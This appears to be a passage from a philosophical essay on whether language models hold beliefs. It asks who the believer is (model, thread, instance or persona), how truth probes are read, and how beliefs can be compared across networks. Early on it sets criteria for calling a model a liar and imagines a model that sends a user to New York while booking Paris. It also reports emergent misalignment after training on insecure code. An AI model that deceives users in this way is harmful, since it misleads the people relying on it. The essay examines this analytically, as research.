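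A mismatch between a probe and a model's words is a reason to investigate, but rarely a reason to accuse the model of lying or deception. It is reasonable to say the model lied if it gives a false answer in its own voice to someone who sincerely wants to know, and elsewhere in the same conversation relies on content that contradicts that answer. Calling this deception also requires evidence that the answer depends on what the listener would come to believe.

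In the BBC case, none of this evidence exists yet. If the user asked where to meet the French president and the model suggested Paris, its earlier answer of "New York" would probably have been just a report of what the BBC had said. But suppose the model was arranging the meeting and told the user to fly to New York while it booked a room for the president's staff in Paris. If it stopped naming New York once the user had seen the booking, there would be good reason to call it dishonest.

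## Whose beliefs they are, and when two models disagree

If Maria believes that the Louvre is open on Tuesdays and Tom believes that it is closed, they disagree, but neither has contradictory beliefs, because that would require one person to believe both. It is harder to say how many believers there are when a chatbot tells one user that the capital of France is Paris and another that it is New York, because the two conversations use the same weights but nothing said in one is available in the other.

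### Model, conversation or thread

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem. They point out that it arises even for someone who thinks talk of a model's mind is only a useful fiction.

The beliefs might belong to the model itself, the function that its weights and architecture define. Chalmers reportedly looks for something that really processes the conversation, lasts through it, forms a unified system, and has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that its behavior varies too much. As interpretationists, they look for whatever they can predict well by attributing a coherent, fairly simple set of beliefs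 and desires to it. They find that this works for single conversations but not for whole models.

Hardware is no better a candidate for the believer, because one chip can process many conversations at once, and one conversation can move from a server in New York to another in Texas. That leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the company switches the conversation to a different model.

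Beckmann and Butlin object to treating a thread as the subject because switching models partway through loses stored information. At every token, each attention head stores vectors that later tokens can use, but a new model can't use the old model's vectors and has to compute its own from the text. For example, when Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began. A different model that took over after "His hunger" would receive those two words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Or suppose the old model represented a user's claim as false without saying so, and the new one represents it as true. Then either the thread is the subject and has changed its mind for no reason, or each instance is a subject and the two disagree.

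Jonathan Birch thinks even one model's successive steps are linked only by the transcript and the weights, which is too loose a connection for a subject to last through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that a model with the same weights can recompute all those numbers from the transcript, as routinely happens when a conversation changes servers. But the "rabbit" example is evidence that earlier states affect later behavior, and a contradiction over several turns requires at least such an effect.

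### Personas as subjects

A virtual instance can also change character partway through. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that recurs across conversations and has broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Researchers have found directions in activation space, called persona vectors, that change a model's character on almost any topic. In one case of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to half of the test questions after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the weights already contained ways of producing such answers, and that the training made them accessible by moving the model along an "evil" direction. The weights may therefore contain contradictory lines of inference, with the persona determining which are active.

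Lu and colleagues recorded the average activations of three models as they played 275 characters. Four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons. Lu and colleagues also used a conversation that gradually led Qwen 3 32B to say it was conscious. Chalmers calls the character it took on "Aura". The model's activations drifted away from the assistant end during the conversation, and the behavior disappeared when the researchers kept the activations near that end. Beckmann and Butlin then edited the stored vectors from the model's earlier turns. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model always called itself a "language model".

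They propose two further candidates. An instance-persona is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, so a shift from assistant to Aura would replace one mind with another. A model-persona is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, so every conversation with Aura would involve the same mind. A user who lost their account and got the same model to produce Aura again would be talking to the same Aura.

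| Subject | Conflicting beliefs in two conversations | Conflicting beliefs within one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | one subject contradicts itself | one subject contradicts itself |
| Virtual instance | two subjects disagree | one subject contradicts itself or changes its mind |
| Instance-persona | two subjects disagree | two subjects if the persona changed, otherwise one |
| Model-persona | one subject if both have the same persona, otherwise two | two subjects if the persona changed, otherwise one |
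| None | two texts conflict | two passages conflict |

Each persona view has an awkward consequence. An instance-persona that begins halfway through a conversation already has access to its predecessor's stored states, much as Phineas Gage kept his memories after an iron rod damaged his brain and changed his personality. People usually regard Gage as the same person before and after the injury. The model-persona can believe both p and not-p if two users give Aura plausible but incompatible accounts of a recent event. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is imperfect because a person can remember and reconsider the earlier belief, whereas neither conversation has access to the other. Describing them as two instances that disagree seems more useful, since it predicts that neither will show any sign of conflict.

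Both views also need personas to have fairly sharp boundaries, and the evidence that they do is preliminary. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that the ordinary notion of an AI surely doesn't include regions of activation space. That matters little if the aim is to predict behavior. Circularity is a more serious danger. If we draw a new boundary wherever beliefs conflict, no subject will ever contradict itself, just as a theorist who can posit unlimited fragments can explain any behavior. We need other evidence for the boundary, such as which stored states can affect which answers.

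Lampinen and colleagues gave a model a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The factuality direction reversed repeatedly as the model processed each side's turns, even though they had fitted this direction to stay constant on "opposite day". If the readings were one subject's beliefs, that subject would be changing its mind every turn without new evidence. The researchers attribute the reversals to role-play, partly because replaying conversations that another model had written produced similar effects. If they are right, the readings concern what each character would claim, and we can't use them to determine how many believers there are.

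Perhaps there is no subject to hold the beliefs. Batson's comparison of a model to a book fits this view, and The Decoder suggests that expecting a model to be coherent like a person may be a category error. But in the same article, Batson also imagines that Claude "wanders off" and leaves the user talking to something else, which sounds more like one subject replacing another than like there being no subject at all.

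### How much instances differ

Smolin and Wilder measured how far instances of one model diverge. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 cases from their three domains and had them reason about, for example, how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. They sampled this reasoning several times for each case, then asked for a probability several times from the end of each sample. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

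Smolin and Wilder calculated what share of the variation in answers to a single case came from differences between branches. Suppose one branch gives 0.2 and 0.4, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The four answers have a variance of 0.02, and the branch averages, 0.3 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.01, so the share is one half. They typically found a share of about that size. The rest of the variation was between answers that followed identical reasoning.

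The figure compares answers only within a case, so it does not show that instances share only half their beliefs. If every branch rated one player at about 0.9 and another at about 0.1, that agreement would not affect the figure. Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's reported probabilities predicted its decisions, and whether its decisions predicted those probabilities. Evidence from a different branch usually had some predictive value, but evidence from the same branch generally predicted better, sometimes much better.

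Whether to attribute a belief to the weights or to a single conversation depends on the purpose. What a model learned in training can often be called the model's belief. But if one branch puts a player at 0.7 and another at 0.3 after separate reasoning, they are more like two jurors who heard the same evidence and deliberated alone. Better evidence of incoherence would be a single branch that reported 0.3 and then bet as if the probability were 0.7. These results also count against treating the outputs as unrelated to one another, though a sceptic could say that earlier text simply makes some numbers more likely.

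### Whether two networks can share a content

Two subjects disagree only if their beliefs conflict, so we need a way to compare the contents of beliefs across networks. Separately trained models have different weights and often activations of different lengths, so the vector (0.5, 3) in one model has no particular relation to (0.5, 3) in another.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the position of an activation pattern in a network's state space captures its meaning, and that similar concepts lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions with the same meanings. Whether two dimensions mean the same thing is itself a question about sameness of content, so the proposal assumes what it was supposed to explain.

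Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare distances instead of dimensions. Suppose that in one network, red is 2 from purple and 4 from green, and purple is 5 from green. If the corresponding distances in another network are 4, 8 and 10, the two sets correlate perfectly, even if one network has three units and the other has ten.

To test this, they trained small networks to sort 627 color samples into five categories. They encoded the light readings in four ways, like species with different senses, and trained five networks on each encoding from different random weights. For any two networks with the same encoding, the distances between samples correlated at more than 0.87. Between networks with different encodings, the correlations were above 0.8 for three of the encodings and somewhat lower for the fourth, which only numbered the samples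 in order. But all the networks had learned the same five labels, which alone would tend to group the samples in the same way.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argued that similar contents can't substitute for identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma. A theory that assigns the sentence a merely similar content therefore gets its truth conditions wrong. Requiring only rough truth doesn't help, because cats resemble dogs in many ways, yet calling a cat a dog would not be even roughly right.

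One model can affirm something similar to what another denies without the two disagreeing. If one believes that Nixon is dead and the other believes that he is not in a coma, both are right. So a correlation of 0.87 can't establish that two networks contradict each other.

Fodor and Lepore's argument leaves open whether networks can share contents. Two people may associate very different things with death and still disagree about whether Nixon is dead, because their words have the same truth conditions. If externalists are right, the fact that both people's words are linked to Nixon can help give them the same truth conditions. Externalism also implies that matching geometry isn't enough for shared content, since the models from the two planets with different cities called Paris had identical activations but represented different cities. On this view, similar geometry is evidence that two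 models divide up a subject in the same way, but something else has to determine what their states are about.

### Are models becoming more alike?

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) proposes that more capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Gröger and colleagues tested it again in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), correcting for chance similarity. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size after this correction. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs were nearest neighbors, but not about the distances between them. If this is right, models may agree that the Louvre belongs with the Musée d'Orsay without meeting Laakso and Cottrell's stricter test of matching distances.

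Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make the overall trend disappear, because it adjusts the highest score found across many layers. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

Models can also be highly similar for reasons unrelated to learning. On a common measure of overall similarity, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average score of 0.864 between models with random weights, which presumably don't share beliefs, and only 0.612 between trained ones. The trained models were more alike in how they processed their input than in the reasoning that followed, so even two models that represent a question similarly may use that representation differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects such results to the disjunction problem. Two models could match because both represent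 cats or because both track what people write about cats, and we couldn't tell which from the match alone.

### One probe, four worlds

Copies of a single model avoid some of these difficulties because they start from the same weights. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 artificial documents each. All four sets described the same kinds of people using AI assistants for the same tasks, but each gave a different reason why most people use them: to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals, or simply to get a task done. Only one motive can predominate, so these claims are contraries, and all four would be false if none did.

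The researchers fitted one truth probe to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations and the negations of those statements. They then applied it unchanged to the three copies trained on each set of documents. In each case, the claim from a copy's own documents scored higher than the rival claims. When the researchers negated all the claims, the score of the copy's own claim fell relative to the others. This is close to the experiment proposed earlier, in which copies are trained on different claims about the capital of France.

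The result could mean that the copies disagree about users, or that training changed what the probe detects. Kumar and colleagues tested the probe inside each trained model on 200 new statements about cities and translations. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, so it still separated true statements from false ones on those subjects. A general rise in scores can't explain the main result, because that result compares claims within the same copy. Familiar words can't explain it either, because a negated claim contains nearly the same words as the original.

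But none of these checks tests what the probe detects in claims about AI users. It might respond to whatever the training text presents as established. For claims about cities, being presented as established is almost the same as being true, so the probe could have been detecting this from the start, with no shift in what it detects. The readings alone can't distinguish copies that believe different things from copies that merely register what their documents presented as established.

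Copies trained on documents about exploitation attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies. In a game where they could send up to $10 to a partner who might return some of it, the copies trained on exploitation sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The copies' estimates of users' motives also continued to differ after they were told that they had been trained on something false, which counts against mere acceptance.

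Training on exploitation also raised scores for traits such as Machiavellianism, so some of the behavior may come from a changed character instead of a belief about users. But limiting the copies' drift away from the assistant persona left most of the differences in belief and trust intact. When the copies had no information about a partner's past, even the distrustful ones sent more money than the original model, which doesn't fit a general belief that people are exploitative. Disagreement about users is still the best explanation of the results as a whole, but the evidence for it comes from the behavior at least as much as from the probe.

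### The Louvre on Tuesdays

Suppose two separately trained models process the sentence "The Louvre is open on Tuesdays". Model A's truth probe gives the sentence a raw score of 1.5, which counts as true, and model B's gives it −0.5, which counts as false. To disagree, the models must be right or wrong about the same thing, but they don't have to run at the same time, since people today can disagree with Aristotle.

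Model A might take "the Louvre" to mean the museum of that name in Abu Dhabi, or might have learned from an outdated timetable. Researchers could specify the Paris museum and the current year, and ask each model which city a visitor would need to visit. If both probes then gave the same result, the models would only have interpreted the original sentence differently.

The raw scores also need a common scale. Suppose that A's probe gives known falsehoods an average of −1 and known truths an average of 2, while B's averages are −3 and 0. On the calibrated scale from the role-play experiments, A's score is (1.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83 and B's is (−0.5 + 3)/3 = 0.83. Relative to other sentences, this one scores fairly close to a typical truth in both models, and the verdicts are opposite only because of where each probe's threshold lies. If B's averages were also −1 and 2, its score would be (−0.5 + 1)/3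 = 0.17, and the difference would be real. The researchers should then test "The Louvre is closed on Tuesdays" as well, because B's low score may mean only that B has no information.

Next, both models must have the same kind of attitude toward the claim. If A's prompt included a user's itinerary with the Louvre on Tuesday, A might be accepting the claim for the sake of the plan rather than believing it. Testing both models without that prompt, and then varying the evidence and the stakes separately, would help tell acceptance from belief.

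Finally, the researchers could ask both models to plan a trip to Paris. If A schedules the Louvre for Tuesday and B for Wednesday, their plans fit the readings. But B might have chosen Wednesday only to avoid crowds, so the researchers should also shift the state read by B's probe towards "true" and see whether Tuesday becomes an option. If A avoided Tuesday too, despite its high score, the fault would more likely be in A's probe.

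If the difference remains after all of these checks, the models disagree, and B is right, because the Louvre in Paris closes on Tuesdays. A company might also switch a user from A to B while the user is planning the trip, so that the advice changes. If the beliefs belong to the thread, one adviser has changed its mind without learning anything new, but if they belong to the virtual instance, the user has consulted two advisers who disagree.
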